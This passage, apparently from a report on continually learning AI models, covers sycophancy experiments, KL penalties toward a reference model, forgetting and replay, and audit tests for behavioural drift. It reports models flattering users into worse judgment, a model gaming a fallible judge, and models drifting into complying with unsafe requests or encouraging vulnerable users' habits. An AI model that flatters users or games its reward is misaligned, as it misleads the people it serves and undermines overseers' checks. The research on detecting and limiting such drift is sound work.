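- On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Other measures gave conflicting results for one of the three.
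- Among the most active 1% of users, version changes went with lower variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

The hypothesis predicts these downward turns, because newer versions had learned from more recent human data. However, Qiu and colleagues don't know what caused the turns and call the evidence preliminary. People may have used the newer versions for different work. The data also show a narrower range of topics, but not that anyone's beliefs became wrong or harder to change.

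### What flattery does to people's judgment

Experiments can show more directly whether a model changes its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model.

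After eight turns, the flattered group rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. There, the flattered group rated themselves 43 to 62% higher on being in the right and were 21 to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to either outcome.

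People also rated the flattering model's replies higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on their ratings would have favoured the model that had distorted their judgment. In the imagined disputes, though, the other model sided with the people who had judged the participant to be in the wrong, so its criticism may explain part of the gap.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one that took no side. For three weeks, 1,364 people used either a flattering model, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

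The flattered group's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The flattered group was also less satisfied with real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Flattery made no detectable difference to how much time people spent with others, how well understood they felt by other people, or their intellectual humility.

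People felt slightly better understood by the AI as the weeks went by, especially in the flattered group, even though the model never changed and kept no memory between conversations. If Cursor or OpenAI saw such a rise after a series of updates, they could easily attribute it to the updates.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

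### Advice that improves judgment

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the best evidence against general alarm. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing, forecasting share prices and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more flattering.

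The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

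The more flattering chatbot weakened the convergence but didn't leave people further apart than having no chatbot did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the preference for flattery in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, because the ordinary chatbot was already flattering and people may like some flattery without always wanting more.

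Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a certain amount of flattery and allow for it, so it misleads them only when there is more than they are used to. If so, a model that becomes more flattering with each update could keep misleading its users, at least for a while, because its flattery would keep exceeding what they are used to. Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't test this because the chatbots in their experiment were fixed.

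Convergence alone isn't reassuring. Qiu and colleagues treat the narrowing of opinion as a warning sign, while Conlon and Schwardmann take it as a sign that the AI isn't pushing people to extremes when those with opposite leanings move closer together. The gain in accuracy supports Conlon and Schwardmann's reading for questions that have correct answers. For questions of taste or morality, we can't tell from either study whether people moved in a good direction.

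People often want their preferences to change, and some changes make them better judges. A passenger who has learned the refund rules from the railway assistant will rate a correct refusal higher than she would have on her first day. Discarding her new rating because the assistant influenced it would mean favoring the judgment she made when she knew less. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, and that people generally accept this. In their view, preferences form through interaction, so an AI system should keep its influence within limits that people would endorse on reflection. They propose a framework but don't test it.

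### Telling welcome change from unwelcome change

One possible test is to ask people who haven't used the system. If newcomers dislike answers that long-term users love, the users' standards have probably changed. The comparison works best if the company randomly delays access for some people, since people who avoid AI may differ from users in other ways. But newcomers lack whatever the users have learned. On the refund question, they would agree with the passenger's first-day view. And if the assistant's advice spreads through friends and online forums, there may be few people left whom it hasn't influenced.

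Another approach is to wait and ask people again after time away from the system. By then, the pleasure of being praised has worn off and the refund claim has been settled. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a break returns Bob to his natural state, and he objects to what the system did. But a break also returns Diana to the couch, where she objects to the nudges, so the test rejects both changes. When influence lasts, the test can fail in the opposite direction and accept a bad change, because a false belief the system taught can survive a month's break just as a true one can.

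Informed reflection requires more of people. The company would tell them the relevant facts and how the system had influenced them, then ask whether they endorsed the change. The labelling instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, come close to this. They count a change of values as distortion if the user later disowns it, for example by saying they were "talked into" it, and attributes it to the AI. Regret that the user doesn't attribute to the AI doesn't count.

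These criteria should produce few false alarms, but they miss the most successful manipulation. The system has changed the person doing the reflecting, and someone who has fully adopted the new view has no regret to report. Philosophers have proposed an ideal judge who is fully informed, impartial and calm, but as Carroll and colleagues note, no real person can reach that state. Regret also doesn't always show that the influence was bad, since people sometimes resent good advice.

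*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to know why a person's answers changed to judge whether the change is legitimate. They should give the later answers more weight if the person has thought harder about the information, but treat the difference as noise if the answers merely fluctuate.

A company could investigate the cause by giving other people the same facts without the chatbot's warmth or persistence. If the facts alone change their views in the same way, flattery probably wasn't responsible. This test would distinguish the passenger who learned the refund rules from the clerk who merely got used to a phrase. The test can still mislead if the facts are true but one-sided, as the ordinary chatbot's arguments were in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The company would then need someone who hadn't learned the subject from the same chatbot to supply the missing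 facts.

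## Holding a changing model close to a trusted reference

A company can limit how far users' feedback moves its model, even though it can't stop their standards from shifting. It chooses a trusted earlier version as the reference model, often the last one that passed its full set of tests, and adds a term to training that penalizes the new model for differing from the reference.

### The KL penalty

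Let π_ref be the reference model's policy. In each context, training looks for the policy π that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the sum of π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over all responses y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes this as standard practice, with the first fine-tuned version as the reference, and gives InstructGPT and Claude as examples.

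The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^{r(y)/β} / Z,

where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, use the formula for π* to replace r in the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is π = π*. Training therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward.

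Suppose a passenger asks the railway assistant whether her letter of complaint is any good. The reference model gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10%. Feedback gives flattery a reward of 1 and honesty 0, and β is 1.

| Share of flattering answers | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
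| 23% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 |

The best score comes at 23%. Further training with the same reward and the same reference leaves the share there.

The table also shows that dropping an answer the reference gives 10% of the time adds only 0.11 to the divergence, however valuable that answer is. If the reference model tells one passenger in ten about the rail ombudsman, an update could remove that advice with almost no penalty. The reversed measure, KL(π_ref ‖ π), grows without limit as the model's probability of giving such an answer approaches zero, so it protects rare safeguards better.

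### When the reference moves with the model

A company that updates its model often may prefer the latest version as the reference, since that is the model its users know. In the example, feedback can multiply the odds of flattery by e (about 2.7) again after each reset of the reference.

| Round | Flattery, fixed reference | Flattery, reference reset each round | KL from the previous version, with resets | KL from the original, with resets |
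|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 23% | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 23% | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |

By the fifth round the share is 94%. Someone who compared each version only with the one before would see three changes of similar size, none of them alarming, but the distance from the original grows much faster than they would expect from those changes.

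Resetting the reference to the current model slows drift but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that k rounds of training with resets, each with a penalty of strength β, have the same optimal policy as training against the original reference with a penalty of β/k. At Cursor's pace of more than 400 versions a quarter, resetting at every release would reduce the effective penalty to less than 1/400 of its stated strength within a quarter, if each round reached its optimum and feedback kept rewarding the same behavior.

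Even a fixed reference limits drift only while the reward stays bounded. If passengers come to enjoy flattery more, and its reward advantage rises from 1 to 3, the share of flattering answers reaches 69% even if the reference is never reset. A company that wants to limit drift also has to cap how much more reward one answer can get than another.

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) describes the signs of this kind of drift during training. The reward rises steadily, the KL divergence from the reference climbs without levelling off, and scores on a separate test fall, typically over 100 to 300 training steps. Verma recommends a stronger penalty on that divergence. Refreshing the reference about every 100 steps is safe only if the training method is designed for a moving reference. If the reference is meant to preserve what the original model could do, refreshing it weakens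 that protection.

Some evidence favours resets. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the fixed reference didn't close the gap. But on a set of general instructions, the fixed reference did slightly better for two of three model sizes. Larger models, rather than people, judged both tests, so the results don't show whether resets protect against flattery that people like.

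### When the penalty is worth its cost

The same experiments suggest that the penalty matters most when the reward is easy to game. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using another small language model to judge its answers. Without the penalty, it learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%.

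When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty made almost no difference to that model's score (72.4% with it, 72.9% without) and lowered a smaller model's score (44.2% with it, 52.1% without). Some developers now leave the penalty out when they train on rewards that a program can verify. Users' reactions are more like the judge that gave the model undeserved credit, so a company that trains on those reactions has more reason to keep the penalty.

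Ackermann and colleagues propose a replacement that needs no reference. It steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when the weights change slightly, on the theory that such peaks are usually errors in the reward. This method reached 67.8% with the fallible judge. But they acknowledge that it may not help when the reward is wrong over a broad region. A general human liking for flattery could cause that kind of error.

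### How far training moves a model by itself

Some kinds of training keep a model close to its starting point without any penalty for moving away. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. The tasks were maths, science questions and tool use for a language model, and picking up a can for a robot. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same level of skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened older abilities as it improved performance on the new task.

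To find out why, they built a small experiment they could repeat many times. A network that could already recognise clothing and handwritten digits learned to classify digits as odd or even. Any even label counted as right for an even digit, so many different policies were equally accurate. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task alone, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models it explained 71%. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58% in the small experiment, depending on the measure.

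Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Well-chosen examples can therefore limit forgetting as well as on-policy training does. They still don't know why moving further from the original model on a new task disrupts old ones, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

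How far a model moves during training only partly explains how much of its earlier performance it keeps. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two runs moved almost equally far by another measure of distance, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%. The run that kept 95% had learned from its own answers, scored by a teacher.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent datasets, one after another, covering areas such as medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The models forgot a great deal under reinforcement learning, and the usual KL penalty slowed learning without preventing the loss. They argue that earlier studies used older datasets, so the models may have seen similar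 material in pretraining, which would make those skills easier to keep.

Their explanation is that developers compute the penalty on the wrong requests. Training on refund questions penalizes changes in how the assistant answers refund questions, but its Welsh can deteriorate without affecting the penalty at all. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss on an old task is at most

B √(H · D / 2),

where B is the range of the reward on that task, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the old policy and the new one, measured on the *old* task. The guarantee is demanding. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, keeping the loss below 0.1 requires D to be below 0.00002.

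The two findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and still cause too much. Distance on the new task can predict forgetting when the old and new tasks resemble each other, but a company can't assume that everything its model does resembles the new task.

### Replaying old data

The simplest way to preserve a model's performance on an old task is to keep training on it. InstructGPT's developers did this in 2022 by mixing some of the pretraining objective into RLHF, to limit the damage to general abilities. Hou and colleagues describe later work that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on large amounts of new text, with almost no loss of performance on the old text, by adjusting the learning rate and mixing in a small share of the original data.

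A model can need replay even when its tasks never change. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and learns from the differences in reward. If all the answers are right, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. A skill the model has mastered therefore drops out of training until the model starts to lose it. If the model loses the skill completely, all its answers are wrong, and it again learns nothing because the rewards are equal.

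To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the models on them, one copy in the original order and another in shuffled order. For each question, they compared a copy's best accuracy during training with its accuracy at the end. The copies trained in the original order lost more accuracy in all six settings. In the worst case, Llama on coding problems, the average loss was 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 after shuffling.

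A live system can't shuffle in answers it hasn't produced yet, but it can store old ones. Shen and colleagues trained on

loss on current answers + λ · loss on replayed successes,

with λ set to 1 and as many old answers as new ones in each step. In the copies that saw the original order, this reduced the loss of earlier gains in all six settings, by between 0.8 and 6.9 points. It also raised the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would succeed. Accuracy on a single attempt rose in three settings and fell in three. Adding replay to reinforcement learning itself also reduced forgetting, with final accuracy as good or better.

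A program had checked that these successes were real. If users' approval had decided what was stored, the store could contain false refund promises that passengers had liked, and replay would train the model on them repeatedly. Replay also protects only the behaviour that the store covers. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into their training, and the model still learned to encourage vulnerable users' habits. Storing customers' conversations for replay also creates a privacy problem, which a company can partly avoid by writing its own examples of the behaviour it wants to keep.

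### Protecting weights and adding new ones

If the old data is no longer available, a penalty on the weights can partly replace it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, adds

(λ/2) Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)²

to the loss, where θ̃_k is the value of weight k after the old task. F_k measures how strongly the model's probabilities on that task react to a small change in the weight. The network can change unimportant weights freely, while changes to the important ones are expensive. For small changes, this approximates the KL divergence on the old task, so it limits drift there without needing the data at every later step.

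Calculating F_k for billions of weights takes a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues' method, Continual Policy Optimization, instead treats the weights that moved most during an earlier task as the important ones and penalizes further changes to them. It consistently reduced forgetting in models of three sizes. The method assumes that most weights that move a lot are important, which the paper's mathematics supports only under certain conditions. Shenfeld and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because even importance-weighted changes explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting.

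Another approach is to freeze the original weights and train a small adapter for each new task. The survey *Beyond Static Models*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), compares seven methods on an older model, T5-Large, using two benchmarks with two task orders each. These are four of the averages.

| Method | Average score at the end | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 26.2 | 40.1 |
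| EWC | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| A new adapter for each task, kept from overlapping with the old ones | 47.9 | 9.1 |
| Learned prompts for each task | 50.7 | 14.8 |

Freezing the original model isn't enough, because a single shared adapter gets overwritten just as the full model would. Separate modules do much better, but they learn less from one another, and the system has to recognise which ones a request needs. A passenger who asks in Welsh about a refund, for example, needs both the Welsh module and the refund module. Adapters also don't make up for bad training. Kongsilp's self-judging models got worse under all four adapter designs.

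### Keeping old preferences while learning new ones

These techniques were mostly meant for skills, where yesterday's right answer is still right. Preferences and rules can change. Chen, Sun and colleagues write the general goal for a model whose alignment training continues as minimising

L_pref + λ R(π, π_old) − γ M.

L_pref is the loss on current preferences. R is a retention term that grows as the model moves away from earlier policies people had approved. The KL penalty is the simplest example. M is an optional benefit for using stored records of past preferences. The weights λ and γ set how much the past counts.

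Two earlier methods implement the retention term differently. CPPO adapts the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, weighting examples to balance learning new preferences against keeping old behaviour stable. COPR, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, works out the best policy for each earlier set of preferences and uses those policies as targets while the model learns the current set. LifeAlign later added the stored records by condensing recent preferences into a longer-term memory.

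More recent work relies less on an explicit retention term and more on the choice of training data. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews studies in which roughly on-policy examples reduced forgetting under supervised fine-tuning. It also covers a form of self-distillation, closely related to hindsight self-distillation, in which the teacher sees a demonstration and guides the student's own answers. Researchers have tested these methods mainly for teaching new skills, so it is less clear how well they preserve values.

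Chen, Sun and colleagues point out that most methods treat alignment forgetting and alignment conflict as the same problem. In alignment forgetting, the model loses behaviour that people still want. In alignment conflict, somebody has to choose between two incompatible standards. If the railway starts paying refunds for missed connections on separate tickets, the old refusals are no longer worth keeping, but R would still preserve them.

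### What happens to alignment in practice

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how ordinary training on maths or coding affects unrelated behaviour. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 dimensions of alignment, including refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias, accepting correction and following instructions.

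Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, up or down. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, changed them by an average of 1.53. With a margin of five points, 18 of 60 results shifted after supervised fine-tuning and 3 of 60 after reinforcement learning. All three were in one model, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training but also more likely to make things up.

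They then added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning for two of the models.

| β | Average change, in percentage points | Results that shifted, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change but preserved alignment less well than reinforcement learning. Stopping training early would probably not have had the same effect, because one model's score for following instructions had already fallen 7.4 points by the first check during maths training and ended 11.8 points down.

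The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because the reinforcement learning runs also had a small KL penalty and a lower learning rate. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and dataset only once. More importantly, a program checked every reward, whereas a model that learns from its users trains on their reactions. On-policy training on people's reactions can still damage safeguards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a model complied with more unsafe requests after this kind of training, even though the simulated users had praised its refusals.

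After supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 results improved, 30 got worse and 2 stayed the same. The researchers also trained two of the models with a KL penalty. Stronger penalties generally moved the scores back toward those of the starting model, which could undo improvements as well as damage.

### When the reference is wrong

The main objection to holding a model close to a reference is that it preserves old mistakes and blocks good changes as well as bad ones. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes this problem in image generators, where too strong a pull toward a weak starting model slows learning and can draw the new model back toward low-quality images.

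The formula for π* makes the objection more precise. Suppose the railway renames its tickets, and the reference model uses the new name in one of every 1,000 answers. Passengers' feedback gives the new name a reward advantage of 1, the same as for flattery, and β is again 1. The share of answers with the new name rises from 0.1% to 0.27%, while flattery rises from 10% to 23%. Getting the new name into half the answers would take a reward advantage of 6.9. The penalty depends on how unusual an answer is for the reference model, not on whether it is right, so it almost completely blocks a necessary correction but allows considerably more of a bad habit the reference already had.

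The company can avoid this problem by putting a note with the new ticket names in written memory and showing the same note to the reference model when calculating the penalty. Both models then use the new names, and the penalty hardly changes. This works for facts and simple rules, but not for a skill that the reference model lacks.

For changes that have to go into the weights, the company can update the reference on a schedule. The reference stays fixed between reviews, and a new version replaces it only after people have examined and accepted that version. In the flattery example, the reviewers would see the rise from 10% to 23% and correct it before it became the starting point for the rise to 45%. They should compare the new version with the original model as well as the current reference, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable change. The schedule also depends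 on the reviewers' standards not changing. The clerk who got used to a phrase over a year would have approved it as part of the reference.

A company can also set tighter limits on some behaviours than on others. The formula for the best policy applies separately in each context, so β can differ between them. With β at 5 for questions about money, a false promise that the reference makes 10% of the time would rise only to 12%. With β at 0.2 for small talk, a friendlier greeting that the reference also uses 10% of the time would rise to 94%. This is harder to apply when a single reply mixes the two kinds of behaviour. A kind but false promise of a refund, for example, needs a loose limit on its tone and a strict one on its content.

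Separate parts of the model might handle this better than separate values of β. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest putting safety constraints in frozen layers and letting lightweight adapters learn what users find helpful, though they know of no method that does this yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar division between stable and changeable components. It notes that the weights behind a model's safety behaviour are currently the same ones that change as the model learns, so nothing protects that behaviour. Freezing some layers doesn't guarantee it either, since an adapter can change the input to those layers or what happens to their output.

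The Initiative also proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measured distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation if it moved further. An average distance could hide harm to a small group, just as average approval can. Suppose the limit is an average KL divergence of 0.05. An update that raised the model's chance of flattering each passenger from 10% to 23% would exceed the limit, at 0.07, but one that made the model always flatter the most vulnerable 2% of passengers and treat everyone else as before would pass, at 0.046. The company would have to measure the distance separately for different groups of users and kinds of request, and set the strictest limits where a change could do the most harm.

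## Telling useful adaptation from drift

A company that measures distance learns only how far its model has moved, even if it measures each group of users separately. A KL divergence of 0.07 from the reference could come from the model learning new ticket names or from it learning to flatter users. Users' approval can rise in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. To tell adaptation from drift, the company needs evidence of how the change affects people.

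### A model that stops giving warnings

Suppose 60% of the railway assistant's answers about connections used to include a warning that the company might not refund a missed connection on separate tickets. After three months of learning from ratings, only 20% include it, and the assistant's average rating has gone up.

Passengers may want shorter answers. Many have a through ticket, so the warning doesn't apply to them, and others have already read it many times. But the warning is also bad news, which people may rate lower even when they need it. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

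| What the company can check | If passengers want shorter answers | If passengers dislike bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped getting the warning | Mostly regular travellers and people with through tickets | First-time passengers with separate tickets as well |
| What else changed | Greetings and repetition shrank too | Refusals became rarer, but the padding stayed |
| How passengers rate a six-word warning | About as highly as no warning | Lower than no warning |
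| What happened on the journey | No more passengers than before had to pay for a missed connection | More passengers had to pay |

The first three rows help the company find out why the model changed. The last row matters most, because passengers can sincerely want shorter answers and still be worse off without the warning. To measure the effect, the company could restore the warning for a randomly chosen half of its passengers and compare how many in each half pay for a missed connection.

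Both explanations may be partly right, in which case the company should keep part of the change. If 1,000 passengers with separate tickets each spend five seconds reading the warning, they spend 83 minutes in total. If the warning saves two of them from buying a £60 replacement ticket, most people would probably want to keep it. The warning doesn't save anyone with a through ticket from buying a replacement, so dropping it for those passengers is adaptation. The experiment provides these numbers, but people still have to decide how much reading time is worth spending to avoid one replacement ticket.

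The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar problem with refusals. Users of a coding assistant object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns to comply when someone objects. This helps most users, but it is drift if the assistant now complies just as readily with the few who mean harm. The refusal rate falls in either case, so the company has to test whether the assistant still treats the two groups differently.

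### Noticing that something has changed

A company has to notice a change in its model before it can judge it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that compares two versions of a model using only their answers. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity.

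The test works like a series of bets that the two versions differ. It starts with a stake of 1. For each prompt, a small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, places a bet, and the result multiplies the stake by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the old version's score, b′ is the new version's, and ε is the amount of change that the company is willing to tolerate. If the versions differ by no more than that, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore raises an alarm at 20. If a typical prompt multiplies the stake by 1.03, the alarm comes after about 100 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.02, the same difference takes more than 300.

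The company can check the stake after every prompt and stop at any time without causing extra false alarms, unlike with an ordinary significance test. To try the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. The test caught even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for those that had changed more. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

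However, the test raises an alarm whether toxicity rises or falls, so somebody has to read the answers to find out which happened. The test also covers only behaviour that the company has thought to score. It would not have helped OpenAI with the April 2025 update, because nobody was scoring that update for flattery.

### Noise or a real change

An assistant that learns quickly can also react to changes that haven't happened. In *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, Xu (2026) studied when a system should rewrite its own instructions if some of its feedback is false. In one task, the system sees a number from 1 to 10 and must answer red or blue. The hidden rule depends on whether the number is odd or even, and it reverses around steps 30, 60 and 90 of a 120-step run. After each answer, the system receives a label giving the correct colour, but the software flips 0%,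 10% or 20% of these labels at random.

Suppose 20% of the labels are false and the rule reverses about once in 30 steps. The system has been answering correctly and then gets three contradictions in a row. The odds that the rule reversed just before them started at 1 to 29. If it did reverse, each label contradicts the old rule with a probability of 80%, and if it didn't, with a probability of 20%. Each contradiction therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4:

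1/29 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/29 ≈ 2.2.

After one contradiction, the odds of a reversal rather than a false label are about 1 to 7. After three, a reversal is about twice as likely as a run of false labels.

The system could require more contradictions before changing its conclusion, but it would then detect real reversals later. The table shows this tradeoff at 20% noise.

| Contradictions in a row before switching | Chance that the rule really reversed | Average steps until a false switch, if the rule never reverses | Average steps to notice a real reversal |
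|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 36% | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 69% | 155 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 90% | 780 | 7.2 |

A system that switches after two contradictions would make false switches about as often as the rule really reverses. If it waited for a third, it would give wrong answers for two more steps after each real reversal but make only a fifth as many false switches. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An assistant can be slow to pick up a new ticket name without causing much trouble, but it could cause a lot by abandoning a correct refund rule after a couple of complaints.

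Xu compared several ways of timing the edits, borrowing the idea from the controllers in machines such as thermostats. The model, Qwen3-14B, also rewrote the instructions. The results are averages over five runs with 10% noise.

| When the system tries to edit its instructions | Correct answers | Attempted edits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 47.8% | 0 |
| After any reported error | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| After two errors close together | 89.7% | 10.0 |
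| After two errors close together, undoing the edit if errors then rise | 83.3% | 7.4 |

Waiting for a second error halved the number of edits without a meaningful loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the odds. At 10% noise, each contradiction multiplies the odds that the rule has reversed by 9, and two are enough to make a reversal more likely than noise. Editing after every error also worked well, probably because the editor was given up to eight recent examples, including correct answers, so a single false label would rarely cause it to reverse the rule.

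Undoing bad edits lowered accuracy here. The version that did this kept its instructions fixed for five steps after each edit to see whether errors rose. Five noisy answers are weak evidence, and a bad edit stayed in place while the system collected them. In another task, which involved guessing a hidden number that sometimes jumped, this version's average error was 10.7, compared with 4.4 for the version that waited for more evidence.

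Waiting worked in this experiment because the false labels were random, so they seldom came in long runs. But passengers who dislike warnings are all mistaken in the same direction, and multiplying the odds is correct only when people's mistakes are independent. A thousand low ratings from these passengers would produce enormous odds that the assistant should drop its warnings, even though the ratings are evidence only that people dislike them.

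### Many small steps

Small changes are hard to detect even when the feedback is perfect. Suppose a company wants to know whether an update has raised the share of false refund promises from p₁ to p₂. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise, it needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases for each version. A rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 cases. A rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 160,000, because a difference one tenth the size needs roughly 70 times as many. If the clerk can check 50 bookings a day, the first comparison would take her 46 working days per version and the second 3,200.

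A company that checks 2,300 cases for each release would notice a rise in false promises from 1% to 1.1% only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm. Ten such increases would double the rate, and at Cursor's fastest pace they would take about two days. Each comparison between one version and the next would probably miss the problem, but comparing the tenth version with the original would have the usual 80% chance of revealing it.

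Medical researchers know this problem from trials in which each new drug passes if it is not much worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it in diagnostic software that keeps changing after approval. In the paper's framework, an update is acceptable if no measure of accuracy falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves.

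If a company compares each update only with the previous version and allows a drop of two percentage points, the share of ill patients the software catches could fall from 90% to 70% in ten updates, as long as the software gets slightly better at clearing healthy people each time. Comparing each update with the first version prevents this, but it allows a model that has improved from 80% to 90% to fall back to 78%, so a company needs both comparisons.

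The number of tests matters too. If each test lets through 5% of harmful updates, and a company proposes 400 harmful updates in a quarter, about 20 will pass. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, accuracy regularly decayed under simple policies that ignored the number of tests. Policies that limited the expected number or share of bad approvals over the whole series controlled the decay and still approved most of the useful updates. However, the simulated patients never changed. When the world changes, the original version is no longer a good standard for some answers, and the company has to work out which differences from it are improvements.

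### Testing where a model could go

Comparing versions shows a company how its model has already changed. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also study how a learning system could change. They describe a system by its internal state, including its weights, notes and current conversation, and by its behavioural profile, which is what it can do and tends to do. The profile follows a trajectory as the system learns, and two copies of the same release may follow different trajectories because they have different users.

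Their proposal works like this:

1. Before release, evaluators put many copies of the system through long series of sessions. They script some of the requests, including hostile ones. In other sessions simulated users react to what the system does, or the system chooses its own next task.
2. At regular intervals, they switch off learning and run ordinary tests to measure the profile.
3. They use the records to train a second model that predicts the later profile from the current state and the interactions to come.
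4. After release, this second model forecasts how each copy will develop and flags copies whose future it can't predict well.

The railway might run 100 copies of its assistant through three simulated months with different mixes of passengers. If 12 copies stopped giving warnings, the railway would find out roughly how likely the problem was and which early experiences tended to precede it. Switching off learning during the tests keeps the model from learning to pass them.

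Long runs could reveal side effects that nobody would think to look for. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it more likely to talk about goblins.

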